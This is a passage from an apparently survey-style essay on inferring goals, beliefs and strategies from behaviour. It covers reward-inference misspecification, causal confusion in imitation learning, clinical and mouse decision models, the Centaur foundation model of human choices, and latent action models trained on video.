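These results depend on using a reasonable programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer only an informal argument that realistic accounts are complex. Still, it is hard to avoid their conclusion that anyone who infers goals from behaviour needs what they call normative assumptions. These are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasoning well, and they can't be learned from observation. People rely on them all the time. If a driver skids and swears, we assume that he didn't want to skid. There is nothing wrong with that, but it means that part of any explanation in terms of goals comes from the researcher.

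### How wrong can the assumption be?

Most methods assume either that people choose optimally or that they do so with some randomness. A common version of the second assumption is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its long-run value Q:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(βQ(s, a))

The number β sets how consistent the person is. With β = 1, someone choosing between actions worth 2 and 1 takes the better one 73 per cent of the time.

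Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in these assumptions still leave the inferred reward usable. Perfect optimality has to hold exactly, but Boltzmann rationality can be somewhat wrong. If the person takes every action at least occasionally, and the best action more often than any other, maximising the inferred reward will still lead to the right actions. The driver who ignores ice doesn't meet this condition, because his usual action isn't his best one.

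None of the standard assumptions is robust to a mistake about how much the person discounts the future. In later work, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the possible error on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the inferred and true rewards rank all policies identically and 0.5 means that they are almost unrelated. If the assumed discount rate is even slightly wrong, the error cannot be guaranteed to stay below 0.5. The same is true of mistakes about how actions change the situation.

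Suppose a reward function contains a loss of 90,000 points now and a gain of 100,000 one step later. If the next step counts 0.9 times as much as the present, the two cancel exactly and never influence a choice, so a method that assumes 0.9 can't detect them. If it counts 0.91 times as much, together they are worth 1,000 points, which could outweigh everything else the person cares about.

Few drivers have rewards like that. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid the problem, as long as the true one isn't ruled out. Their results concern what a method can guarantee rather than its typical error. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a more reassuring conclusion by assuming that some reward close to the true one explains the demonstrator's behaviour. The inferred reward then works about as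 well in new settings as the demonstrator does, with a bias that more demonstrations can't remove. But a driver who never notices ice may not be close to optimal for any reward near his own.

Even a good account of someone's biases can go out of date as that person learns. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier models of human error assume that the person's policy stays fixed. A learner driver who brakes at every green light in his first week does so from inexperience rather than a dislike of green lights.

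### Why more information can make a copy worse

In all these cases the error is in a model of the demonstrator, whereas causal confusion affects the policy trained to imitate the demonstrator. De Haan and colleagues compare two policies trained on the same drives, one that sees the dashboard with its brake light and one that doesn't. Only the policy that doesn't see the dashboard drives well, although it has less information.

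Suppose the driver brakes for 20 frames in every 200, and the light appears one frame after he presses the pedal. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong in only two of those 200 frames, when he starts braking and when he stops. A rule based on pedestrians might be wrong in ten, because pedestrians are hard to see. Training will favour the light, as will a test on other recordings of the same driver, so the mistake will show only when the copy has to drive.

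The confusion arises because actions affect later observations. Anything that reveals what the driver did a moment ago helps predict what he is doing now, including the car's recent movements. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic driving game by Dequan Wang and colleagues, who trained the same kind of policy with and without the car's past positions:

| Measure | With past positions | Without |
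|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out demonstrations (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policy with more information predicted the demonstrations better but drove much worse. De Haan and colleagues consider this strong evidence of causal confusion. We would expect this result from causal confusion, but these figures don't show which cue the policy was using.

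To give a policy a feature that predicted actions without causing them, researchers showed it the demonstrator's previous action in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. In Pong, this improved the policy's predictions on held-out demonstrations but lowered its score when it played.

De Haan and colleagues measured how much information each variable gave about the demonstrator's action in one of the control tasks, where an underpowered car has to get up a hill. The two real causes gave 0.377 and 0.707 bits, and the previous action, which wasn't a cause, gave 0.654. Ranking features by how well they predict would therefore put the false cause ahead of a real one. Taking the preceding situation and action into account didn't help, because all three values then fell below 0.03, which would suggest that none of the variables was a cause.

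### Finding the causes by experiment

De Haan and colleagues therefore used interventions. Each of the n variables in a situation may or may not be a cause of the action, so there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. They trained one network to handle all of these sets by hiding a random selection of variables at each training step and including in its input which variables were hidden. For Pong, with 30 variables, the one network covers about a billion policies.

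They chose among these policies in two ways. One was to find situations in which the policies disagreed most and ask the demonstrator what to do. The other was to let the policies act and see which scored highest. A simple regression then estimated how much each variable helped, so they didn't have to try every combination.

In the two control tasks, running the policies and asking the demonstrator both identified the true causes. Running the policies took tens of attempts, while a rival method that learns by imitating whole runs needed about 1,500 in the one task where it was tested. In Pong and one other Atari game, the chosen policies did as well as policies that had never seen the misleading information. Asking the demonstrator was ineffective in the Atari games.

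The method also needs variables that each stand for one thing. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the hill-climbing car's variables together, the score after 20 questions to the demonstrator fell from −140 to −165. With real demonstrations, separating the variables is hard because the data may not determine them.

The demonstrators were trained programs, and the researchers had planted the false cue themselves, so they could check the answer. With a person, the two ways of choosing could give different answers. Suppose a driver brakes at every bridge because he once had an accident on one. A policy that ignores bridges might score higher, so choosing by score would discard the bridge even though it causes him to brake. Researchers would need to ask him, or watch him on roads with and without bridges, to get evidence about why he brakes.

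### Causes that nobody recorded

The true cause may also be missing from the recordings. A hidden confounder is an unrecorded variable that influences two recorded ones and makes them look directly connected. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* gives the example of airline tickets, whose prices and sales both rise during the holidays. Someone who doesn't know the date might conclude that raising prices increases sales. One remedy is to look at price changes caused by something that doesn't affect demand, such as the cost of fuel.

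*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) applies this idea to the brake light, treating the hazard on the road as the hidden confounder because it leads to both the driver's braking and the light.

In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) study a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The demonstrator knows which way the robot is facing, but the policy trained to imitate it has only a compass, whose reading is also affected by an unrecorded wind. In the demonstrations, the compass reading is correlated with the demonstrator's turns. When the wind changes, a policy that relies on the compass steers the robot into walls.

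Across their tasks, methods that ignored the causal structure almost never succeeded. Two new methods that exclude misleading variables achieved about 90 per cent of the demonstrator's success rate on average. However, the researchers have to supply a diagram of what causes what, so the results show how much it helps to know that the compass is a false cue, but not how to discover this.

Sometimes demonstrations record the cause of an action only roughly. In *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, Bo and Ghassami (2026) give the example of a driver who adjusts his braking to how slippery the road feels, while the recordings contain only rough indications of this, such as wheel slip. They show that behavioural cloning can then be biased in new conditions, however many demonstrations it is trained on.

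Suppose the road is wet 30 per cent of the time. When the car ahead is 50 metres away, the driver brakes if the road is wet and coasts if it is dry. He also keeps further back in the wet, so the road is wet in 80 per cent of the recorded moments with a 50-metre gap. A policy that sees only the gap will learn to brake at 50 metres. But if someone set the gap to 50 metres at random times, the driver would brake only 30 per cent of the time.

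Bo and Ghassami argue that a policy should copy what the demonstrator would do most often under that kind of intervention (here, coasting). They prove that this action can be learned from the recordings if the noisy measurements meet certain conditions. On partly simulated hospital data, their method handled changed conditions better than cloning did. Their policy separates the effect of the gap from the effect of the weather, but it leaves out the driver's main reason for braking, the slippery road.

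### Hiding what doesn't matter

A more direct approach is to keep irrelevant features from reaching the policy. *TransMASK* (Parekh, Culbertson and Losey, 2026) trains a mask along with the policy. The mask multiplies each feature by a learned amount, and training tends to preserve the features that consistently help predict the demonstrator's actions. If a robot learns to pick up a green block, the mask should keep the block's position and suppress the positions of other objects.

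The paper's abstract gives an improvement of at least 30 per cent over other methods in changed surroundings, while its introduction gives about 9 per cent. Parekh and colleagues, like de Haan and colleagues, assume that relevant and irrelevant features are already separate.

The mask works because irrelevant things often change while the demonstrator's action stays the same. Clutter on a table often changes in this way, but a brake light rarely does. The mask is therefore likely to be weakest against the cues that best predict the action, and a feature it leaves in may still be a false cause.

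### Right about the robot, wrong about the person

Current robot policies also act on the wrong cues. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language-action policies on two tasks, each recorded from a different camera position. They then tested the policies with the instruction for one task and the camera position of the other. If the gripper first closed nearer the wrong bowl, they counted the policy as following the camera position instead of the instruction.

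Policies trained on the same recordings behaved very differently. One called SmolVLA never followed the camera, but some versions with a different component for processing images and text often did. The recordings therefore don't determine which cue a policy will use. SmolVLA also needed earlier training on robot actions to succeed at the crossed tasks across all camera positions, so a policy that ignores the wrong cue won't necessarily use the right one.

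Causal confusion can also affect inferred goals. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes experiments on three robot tasks in which researchers inferred a reward from people's comparisons of different runs. The inferred rewards relied on false cues even when there were many comparisons. Such a reward misrepresents what people want, so even an accurate reading of it gives a false account of their goals.

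In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot learns to take books from a shelf. In the demonstrations, it pulls a book out horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book is lying on top. Horizontal pulls also tended to go with a white background, so the background helped predict the action without causing it. The trained policy often pulled horizontally when the background was white, even with a book on top, which then fell. It succeeded only 44 per cent of the time.

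One diagnostic method appears to have identified the stacked book as the cause of the failures. Another traced them to the demonstrations that combined a white background with a horizontal pull, and rebalancing the data raised the success rate to 84 per cent. For the original policy, "it pulled horizontally because the background was white" is often the correct explanation. But the demonstrators had no reason to care about the background, and would have pulled the books out in the same way if it had been changed.

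## Have such features been confirmed by evidence from the people or animals themselves?

Researchers who infer a driver's beliefs from his driving can test their model on more of his driving, but this only supports the claim that the model predicts his behaviour. To find out whether he held those beliefs, they need evidence that wasn't used to fit the model, such as what he said at the time, how quickly he reacted or his brain activity. Some evidence of this kind exists for mice and for people in laboratory experiments, and it usually supports a fairly modest claim. For the doctors whose decisions Hüyük and colleagues modelled, there are only other doctors' opinions of how clearly the model presents its explanations.

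### What did the doctor believe?

Hüyük and colleagues call their method Interpole. Its first part models how a test result changes the doctor's belief.

Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a patient is impaired. The patient then does badly on a test, and the doctor thinks that 80 per cent of impaired patients and 20 per cent of healthy ones would do that badly. This gives 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for impaired and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for healthy, so the doctor's belief in impairment rises to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or 63 per cent. The full model has three states instead of two and lets the patient's condition change between visits.

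The 80 and 20 per cent are the doctor's opinion of the test, and that opinion may be wrong. A doctor who trusted the test more and put the figures at 90 and 10 per cent would end up 79 per cent sure.

For the second part, the model places a point for each action among the possible beliefs. The closer the doctor's current belief is to an action's point, the more probable the action:

P(a | b) ∝ exp(−η‖b − μₐ‖²)

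Here b is the belief, μₐ is the point for action a, and η sets how consistent the doctor is. If the point for ordering a brain scan is at 60 per cent impaired and the point for not ordering one is at 20 per cent, the boundary between them is at 40 per cent. With η = 10, the first doctor has a 17 per cent chance of ordering a scan before the bad result and a 98 per cent chance after it.

Interpole infers all these numbers together from the recorded results and scans, which is risky because different beliefs can lead to the same behaviour. A doctor who trusts a test too much but waits until they are very sure may act just like one who trusts it correctly and acts when less sure. In a simulation of a doctor who trusted the test too much, Interpole correctly inferred a threshold of about 90 per cent, while a rival method explained the same behaviour with one of about 70 per cent. Hüyük and colleagues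 couldn't check the results for real patients in this way because they had no record of what the doctors believed.

The model's predictions could be checked, and they were weak. Given one visit with a scan and one without, the model would rate a scan as more likely at the correct visit about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A neural network built only for prediction did about as well, at 61 per cent, so the interpretable model lost little accuracy. But both models seem to be missing most of what decided whether a patient had a scan. The records come from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a research project on brain imaging. If the project's timetable determined when some patients had scans, no belief about the patient would predict those scans.

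### Nine clinicians and two questions

Hüyük and colleagues also surveyed nine clinicians from the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and China, without telling them about the method being evaluated. One question showed a patient's history in three forms: the latest result and action, the full list of results and actions, and a path of inferred beliefs drawn inside a triangle. All nine preferred the triangle. The other question compared two ways of describing a doctor's policy, and seven of the nine preferred decision boundaries to a reward function.

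However, each question stated a hypothesis and asked which picture expressed it best, so a clinician could answer without believing the hypothesis. Clinician 7 did this, choosing the triangle as the best picture of "your (false) hypothesis" that the scan had made the patient's impairment more apparent. In this clinician's view, such scans are poor at detecting early dementia, and guidelines recommend them for ruling out other causes, including ones that need surgery. The impairment had become apparent from the patient's score on a cognitive rating scale, and a slight worsening in that score had probably prompted the scan.

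If Clinician 7 is right, the model can't represent the doctor's reason for ordering the scan, because its three states cover only degrees of cognitive decline and not the possibility of a tumour. The estimate that 6.5 per cent of patients had a late diagnosis would also be doubtful, because it depends on the assumption that an earlier scan would have revealed the impairment.

Clinician 9 also liked the triangle but pointed out that it showed the least data of the three options. They added that cognitive function is a continuum and that the triangle wrongly suggests a direct route from normal functioning to dementia.

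The survey is good evidence that clinicians find the explanations readable. It doesn't support any of the four claims about the doctors who ordered the scans, because it didn't ask anyone what they had believed when they ordered one. A better test would have doctors record how likely they think each diagnosis is, and what they want the scan to rule out, before they see the result. Researchers could then compare these notes with the beliefs the model infers from the same doctors' decisions. For now, the real records support at most a weak predictive claim.

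### Mice that change strategy

Mice can't write notes, but researchers can measure their bodies and brains while they make decisions.

In a typical experiment, a mouse sees a stimulus on the left or right and earns a reward for reporting the correct side. *Standardized and reproducible measurement of decision-making in mice* describes a model that applies one rule throughout the session. The probability of choosing the right-hand side depends on a weighted sum of the stimulus contrast, the outcome of the previous trial and the mouse's general preference for one side.

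A hidden-state model has several such rules, and the mouse switches between them. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* explains that each state's weights describe how much the stimulus and other influences, such as recent choices and rewards, matter in that state. Ashwood and colleagues (2022) labelled states of this kind "engaged" and "biased".

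Suppose that in the engaged state the mouse chooses right 98 per cent of the time when the stimulus is on the right and 2 per cent of the time when it is on the left. In a state biased towards the right, the figures are 92 and 82 per cent. A correct choice of right is almost no evidence about the state, because it is likely in both, but choosing right when the stimulus is on the left is 41 times as likely in the biased state. The model also learns how often the states change. If the mouse has a 98 per cent chance of staying in its current state after each trial, a state lasts 50 trials on average, so mistakes should cluster. Under the single-rule model, they would occur more evenly over the session.

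Runs of mistakes can show that a mouse's behaviour changes, but calling the mouse "engaged" also suggests something about its condition. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* tests this kind of interpretation. The researchers trained mice to classify sounds or moving patterns by licking a port on the left or right, though the mice could also do nothing. They put the mice on a running wheel and left long pauses between trials so that arousal would range from drowsy to high. The mice again switched between several states of performance, and their arousal and spontaneous movements predicted these changes.

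This is the kind of outside evidence that the clinical model lacks, because a mouse's alertness and movement are not part of its choices. It supports the pattern claim, since the inferred states go with a measurable difference in the animal. It doesn't show that changing a mouse's arousal would change its strategy. "Engaged" also isn't a reason in the way that "the lane was free" would be a driver's reason, because it describes the mouse's condition rather than something the mouse takes into account.

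There is also evidence from the brain. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches* cites earlier work showing that mice rely on different neural circuits in different states. *Striatal pathways oppositely shift cortical activity along the decision axis* describes a way to look for such differences. Researchers used a laser to inhibit one of two pathways in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, while mice judged which side had shown more cues. A hidden-state model then estimated how much the laser, the cues, the previous choice and the previous reward affected the mice's choices in each state.

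An experiment like this intervenes on the animal, so it can support a causal claim about the pathway. It is less conclusive about the states, because the laser was one of the inputs used to fit them. The model could have grouped trials together partly because the laser affected them similarly, in which case we would expect the effect to differ between states. It would be more convincing to infer the states from trials without the laser and then test whether they predict the laser's effect on the other trials.

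A change in the task can also look like a change in the mouse. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches* criticises earlier models for assuming a single strategy or for not accounting for changes in the environment. If the stimulus appears on the right 80 per cent of the time in one part of the session, a mouse that favours the right when it can't see the stimulus clearly is making a sensible guess. A model that doesn't include this change might assign these trials to a "biased" state, which would describe the choices accurately but wrongly suggest a failure. The single-rule model avoids this mistake in the version of the task where these odds change, because it includes the current block of trials as an input.

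### Ten million choices in words

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict people's choices in 160 psychological experiments, and called the result Centaur. They rewrote the records of 60,092 participants, who made 10.7 million choices, as transcripts of what each person saw, what they chose and what happened next. They describe the whole model, rather than any single feature, as a foundation model of human cognition.

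Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on the tenth of participants they had kept out of training. It assigned an average probability (geometric mean) of about 64 per cent to the responses people actually made, compared with 57 per cent for existing cognitive models, each designed for a particular kind of experiment, and 56 per cent for Llama without the extra training. Centaur did better than the cognitive models in all but one experiment. It also did better when the researchers changed the story around a familiar task from spaceships to magic carpets, and when they added a third option to a task that had two.

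These results support the predictive claim, and two further checks go beyond the participants' choices.

The first used nearly four million response times. People tend to respond more slowly when they are less certain, so Binz and colleagues measured how evenly Centaur spread its probabilities over the possible responses. A statistical model using this measure accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in response times, compared with 77 per cent using the cognitive models' uncertainty and 75 per cent using Llama's. All three figures include consistent differences captured by the statistical model's random effects, so the gaps between the figures are more informative than the figures themselves. Centaur had not trained on response times, so this is independent evidence that its uncertainty is related to something in the participants. But a hard choice will slow people down however they make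 it, so the result is weak evidence about how they chose.

The second check used brain scans of 94 people, each making 300 choices. Centaur's internal activity predicted activity in different regions of each person's brain consistently better than Llama's did. In separate scans of five people reading sentences, the improvement in correlation over Llama was only 0.007 and wasn't statistically significant in any layer of the model.

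Training Centaur on choices made it better at predicting brain activity, which is impressive. But the person's brain and the model both respond to the same events. If a reward has just arrived, both will probably contain information about it, and a regression can use the information in the model to predict brain activity even if the person and the model then use the reward differently. The brain scans therefore support a pattern claim about information in Centaur, but not the claim that people decide in the way Centaur computes its predictions.

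### Does Centaur need to know the task?

Critics doubted that Centaur used information about the task at all. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) altered the transcripts of the four tasks on which Centaur had predicted people best. In one task, participants learn which trees grow well in which garden, and press one key to plant a tree and another to reject it. Liu and Ding removed the instructions, replaced them with an instruction to always answer "J", or removed everything except the sequence of keys the person had pressed.

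Centaur did worse after every change, but it still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks in the first two conditions, and on two of the four when given only the keys. Liu and Ding conclude that it doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

The first two conditions are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Without the instructions, the transcript still describes each tree and the points the person earned, which is enough to work out much of the task. When the instructions say always to answer "J", the transcript shows that the person isn't doing so. Centaur is meant to predict this person's answers, so the instruction should not affect its predictions.

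The result from the condition with only the keys is harder to dismiss. Someone who has pressed the same key five times may well press it again, and a model can use this pattern without any information about the trees. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, also found that Centaur could outperform cognitive models when given no task, and that it did worse than them on other tasks when the history of choices was missing. Driving policies that copy the driver's previous action have a similar problem, but people in experiments do have habits of repeating or alternating, so a model that uses these habits may be right about part of their behaviour. Its success is still not evidence that it captured how they reasoned about the trees.

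A larger test points the other way. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on the same transcripts. They took eight of these and removed information step by step in 27 experiments. The table shows how much of each model's advantage over random guessing remained, on average. A negative number means the model did worse than guessing.

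| What the model receives | Advantage remaining |
|---|---|
| The full transcript | 100% |
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
| The choices and sentence layout, with vague words such as "a shape" in place of what people saw and what happened | −12% |
| The choices alone, with a minimal list of the available responses | −26% |

The instructions mattered little, as Liu and Ding had found, but the content of what people saw and were told mattered a great deal. Oh and Gobet report that the earlier finding about choice histories held on the two sequential tasks Xie and Zhu had examined, but not on average. The disagreement therefore seems to depend partly on which experiments one looks at.

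They also shuffled the earlier trials. This hardly changed the models' predictions in a task where people pick the odd one out of three objects and trial order carries no information, but it did change them in a task where each offer of money depends on the person's previous answer.

These interventions on the trained models support the causal claim that changing what the transcript describes changes the models' predictions. The size of the loss is harder to interpret. The models were not trained on transcripts full of phrases like "a shape", and their doing worse than random guessing suggests that the strange wording itself may have made their predictions worse, in addition to the loss of information. A model trained from the start on choices alone might do better. Oh and Gobet also tested their own models, not Centaur itself, although theirs predicted people about as well as their reproduction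 of Centaur did.

Critics object that Centaur doesn't explain anything, even if it uses the right information. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it is on the way to becoming a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and could be fitted to behaviour from any domain, including non-human behaviour. *Centaur: A model without a theory* describes the collection of experiments as valuable but argues that the model contains no theory.

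Oh and Gobet largely agree. They propose using such models to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable, so that researchers can see where a proper theory is missing something. Even this use has limits. On experiments like those in training, all fourteen of their models beat the best language model without the extra training, but only three did so on 18 new experiments.

### From predictions to strategies

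Binz and colleagues tried using Centaur to find a strategy that people could read. In one experiment, participants chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated it positively. The researchers gave the data to DeepSeek-R1, another language model, and asked it to explain the choices. One of its explanations was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert.

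The explanation is easy to believe, and when the researchers turned it into a formula, it fitted the choices better than the three strategies in the original study. But it fitted much worse than Centaur, scoring 181.7 to Centaur's 72.5 on a measure where lower is better. The researchers looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula didn't. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings, apparently because a more reliable expert had approved of it. When the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, the score fell to 71.7, as good as Centaur's.

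This is a good example of how to correct a plausible label. The researchers conclude that people combine simple rules instead of weighing up all the ratings, but the fit may not distinguish between the two. Counting positive ratings gives every expert a weight of 1. Their formula for following the best expert gives the four experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Averaging the two scores equally gives weights of 1, 0.75, 0.625 and about 0.56. This average also weighs up all the ratings, and it differs only in its weights from the strategy they rejected, which used 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. "She combines two rules" and "she trusts some experts more than others" could then be two descriptions of the same calculation.

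Evidence beyond the choices could help to decide between these explanations. For instance, someone who counts ratings and then checks the best expert might look at the ratings in a different order from someone who weighs them all. The case study relied on how well each formula fitted the choices, so it supports the predictive claim but not one about what the participants were thinking.

Other researchers look for strategies by using models small enough to understand. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2024), in *Discovering Cognitive Strategies with Tiny Recurrent Neural Networks*, fitted very small recurrent networks to the choices of people and animals. These networks carry a few numbers from one trial to the next as a kind of memory. Mattar (2025) reports that networks with one to four units predicted individuals' choices better than dozens of classical models across six reward-learning tasks.

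If the network has only one unit, a researcher can plot how that unit's number changes after each reward. In a simple classical model, the value of an option moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest outcome. If the fraction is 0.2, a reward of 1 raises a value of 0 by 0.2 and a value of 0.5 by 0.1, so plotting the change against the current value gives a straight line. If the network's changes lie on a curve, the person or animal may be learning in a way the classical model leaves out.

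This makes the trained network unusually easy to understand, but researchers still have to label the number, and choices alone don't show that an animal keeps track of it. In UC San Diego's *How Do We Reach Decisions?*, Mattar compares the approach to a detective "uncovering how decisions are actually made". Better predictions are a good reason to take a strategy seriously, but showing that an animal actually uses it requires evidence from the animal. Oh and Gobet mention a network by Jensen and colleagues that comes closer to meeting this standard. It learned when to plan ahead, and its simulated plans resembled patterns of activity in the hippocampus of rodents, although the resemblance doesn't show that the animals plan in the same way.

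*Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (2025) uses a language model to write short programs that reproduce human and animal choices, and offers them as hypotheses about cognition. Readers may be especially tempted to treat the programs' variables as the contents of an animal's mind, because a program is easier to read than a network and its variables can have names from the start.

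## Are the "latent actions" inferred from video really actions?

Researchers call the code that a latent action model infers from video a "latent action" before they have trained the model, even though the standard version never sees a recorded action during training. Whether the code represents actions depends largely on what else is moving in the video.

### Two networks and a short code

A latent action model consists of a first network, f, which infers the code z from two video frames, and a second network, g, which rebuilds the later frame o′ from the earlier frame o and the code:

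z = f(o, o′)

ô′ = g(o, z)

Training adjusts both networks together to minimise the average of ‖ô′ − o′‖², the squared difference between the predicted frame ô′ and the real frame o′.

The code is much shorter than a frame, so the first network can't pass on all of o′. The code has to contain the information that most helps the second network predict o′ and can't be worked out from o. In dashboard footage, that could be the driver's braking or an oncoming lorry, because both change the picture and the squared error doesn't distinguish between their causes.

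If the codes record lorries, a policy trained on them will learn to predict lorries. Researchers use a few recordings with known actions to translate the codes into movements, but these recordings may not correct the problem.

### Why the largest change wins

Zhang and colleagues made the problem solvable by replacing both networks with linear functions. They write the later frame as o′ = o + q + ε, where q is the change caused by the action and ε is every other change. The code is z = Co + Do′ and the prediction is ô′ = Ao + Bz, where A, B, C and D are matrices that training adjusts. Substituting these into the prediction error gives

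o′ − ô′ = (I − A − BC − BD)o + (I − BD)(q + ε)

where I is the matrix that leaves a frame unchanged. If the changes are uncorrelated with the current frame, the two terms add separately to the average squared error. Training can remove the first by setting A = I − BC − BD, which leaves

loss = average of ‖(I − BD)(q + ε)‖²

The matrix BD compresses the total change into the few numbers of the code and expands it again. Choosing BD to lose as little as possible is the task of principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions in which data vary most and drops the rest. The action and the background appear in the loss only as a sum, so the loss does not favour the action.

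Suppose the dashboard footage contains only two independent changes. The driver's braking and accelerating cause one, with a variance of 1, and an oncoming lorry causes the other, with a variance of 4. The code is a single number. If it records the driver's effect, the prediction misses the lorry's effect and the average squared error is 4. If it records the lorry's effect, the error is only 1, and any mixture of the two does worse. The trained code therefore records only the lorry's effect and nothing about the driver. More footage of the same kind won't help, because the lorry's effect will still have the larger variance.

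A code with two numbers would capture both changes. But the model could store any reversible mixture of them, much as factor analysts can rotate their factors, so neither number has to represent braking.

Zhang and colleagues simulated the same four-to-one variance ratio with larger frames and codes. The code recorded the other agents' movements first and included them at every code length. When the other agents' effect instead had a quarter of the action's variance, the code recorded the action first.

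The same analysis also gives the best argument for the method. If the background doesn't change, a long enough code recovers all the information about the action without any recorded actions. Random sensor noise does little harm, because it adds equally to the variation in every direction and so doesn't change which directions vary most. In the simulations, noise half as strong as the signal made almost no difference. A video of one robot arm in front of a blank wall comes close to these conditions, but footage from a head-mounted camera is far from them because every turn of the head shifts the whole picture.

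The code can also contain information about the current frame. If an object moves from position 10 to position 12, the code could be 2, the size of the change, or 12, the new position, and the second network could rebuild the later frame from either. In the second case, the same movement gets a different code for each starting position. Zhang and colleagues show that randomly shifting the frames during training fixes this in their linear model. They apply one shift to both frames that the first network sees, and a different shift to both the frame that the second network is given and the one it predicts. The best code then depends only on the difference between the frames.

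### Skilled drivers leave less to record

The derivation assumed that changes are uncorrelated with the current frame, but demonstrators respond to what they see. If the car ahead is very close, the driver will probably brake, and the second network can predict the effect from the current frame alone. The code only has to supply the part of the driver's behaviour that the network can't predict from the frame.

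Suppose the driver's effect still has a variance of 1, but the lorry's is now only 0.2 and the current frame doesn't predict it. If the driver acted at random, a one-number code would record his effect. But if the current frame predicts 90 per cent of the variance in his effect, only 0.1 is left for the code to supply, so the code again records the lorry's effect instead. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, the more predictable the behaviour in the data, the less the code revealed about the actions. They recommend recordings with more random behaviour, and suggest that expert demonstrations may not be enough.

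This is a problem for anyone who wants to explain what people do. A driver often responds to things he can see, such as a slower car ahead, and the second network can predict those responses without the code. Even with no lorry in the picture, the code might mostly record what the network can't predict, such as how hard he happened to press the pedal.

### Background in the best possible code

In *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, Lee, Cho and colleagues prove a more general result about the linear model. If the background of the next frame varies unpredictably in every direction of image space, every optimal code contains some information about that background.

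They prove this by contradiction. The second network gets information about the next background only through the code. Suppose an optimal code contained none of that information. The prediction would then have some error even in the parts of the picture that the code can adjust. Changing only the first network could make the code supply exactly the missing adjustment. This would remove the error in those parts without changing the error elsewhere, so the original code can't have been optimal.

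The theorem rules out a perfectly clean code, but it doesn't determine how much background enters it. Sensor noise also meets the condition, yet Zhang and colleagues found it nearly harmless. A few moving objects may affect only some directions, in which case the condition fails and a clean code remains possible.

Lee and colleagues also tested LAPA, a published latent action model with nonlinear networks, on videos of a robot handling objects. For each video they had a second version in which a different, simulated robot made the same movement. They gave the first network the current frame with the original robot and the next frame with the other robot, then gave the resulting code and the original current frame to the second network. The predicted frame looked more like the other robot, whereas a code that recorded only the movement would have led the second network to predict the original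 robot in its new position.

They measured prediction quality in decibels, where a loss of 10 means ten times the squared error. The result matched the original robot's next frame 7.3 decibels less well than the model's normal predictions did, with about 5.4 times the squared error. It matched the swapped frame only 1.9 decibels less well than the model's normal predictions did for the second version of the videos, with about 1.5 times the squared error.

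The test is somewhat unrepresentative, because the robot's appearance changed between the two frames given to the model, which never happens in ordinary footage. It shows that the code can carry information about appearance and that the second network will use it, but not how much of this information the code carries when the robot's appearance stays the same.

### How much a few labels help

*Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much moving backgrounds harm the policies trained on these codes. The videos showed four simulated bodies, including a running cheetah and a walking humanoid. Unrelated videos played in the background while the camera shook and the bodies changed colour. Behavioural cloning still worked under these conditions when it had all the true actions. The standard latent action model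 did worse than ignoring the unlabelled video and cloning only the few runs with known actions.

They then redesigned the model. A linear probe, a simple formula fitted to read the true action from the code, now had about an eighth of its previous error. But the policy's performance only doubled, which left it barely ahead of cloning the few labelled runs. As part of the redesign, they had lengthened the code from 128 numbers to 8,192 so that it could describe nearly everything that changed, including the action. A probe tests only whether the action can be read from the code, not what else the code contains.

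Nikulin and colleagues achieved a much larger gain by using true actions to train the latent action model itself. They labelled about 2.5 per cent of the data and trained the model so that a linear function of its code would predict those labels. This improved performance 4.2-fold on average, and the resulting policy reached 44 per cent of the score that cloning achieved with every action labelled. The other versions used the same labels only after this training, to translate codes into movements.

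The lorry example shows why labels can work. A code for the driver leaves an error of 4 in the picture and 0 in predicting his action, while a code for the lorry leaves an error of 1 in each. If training weights action errors more than three times as heavily as picture errors, the code for the driver has the lower total error.

Labels didn't remove the background altogether. Nikulin and colleagues could still reconstruct the distracting videos from the model's internal representation of each frame. Labels also helped when the researchers trained the model on three of the bodies and then used it for the fourth, but the result was no better than cloning the fourth body's labelled runs from scratch.

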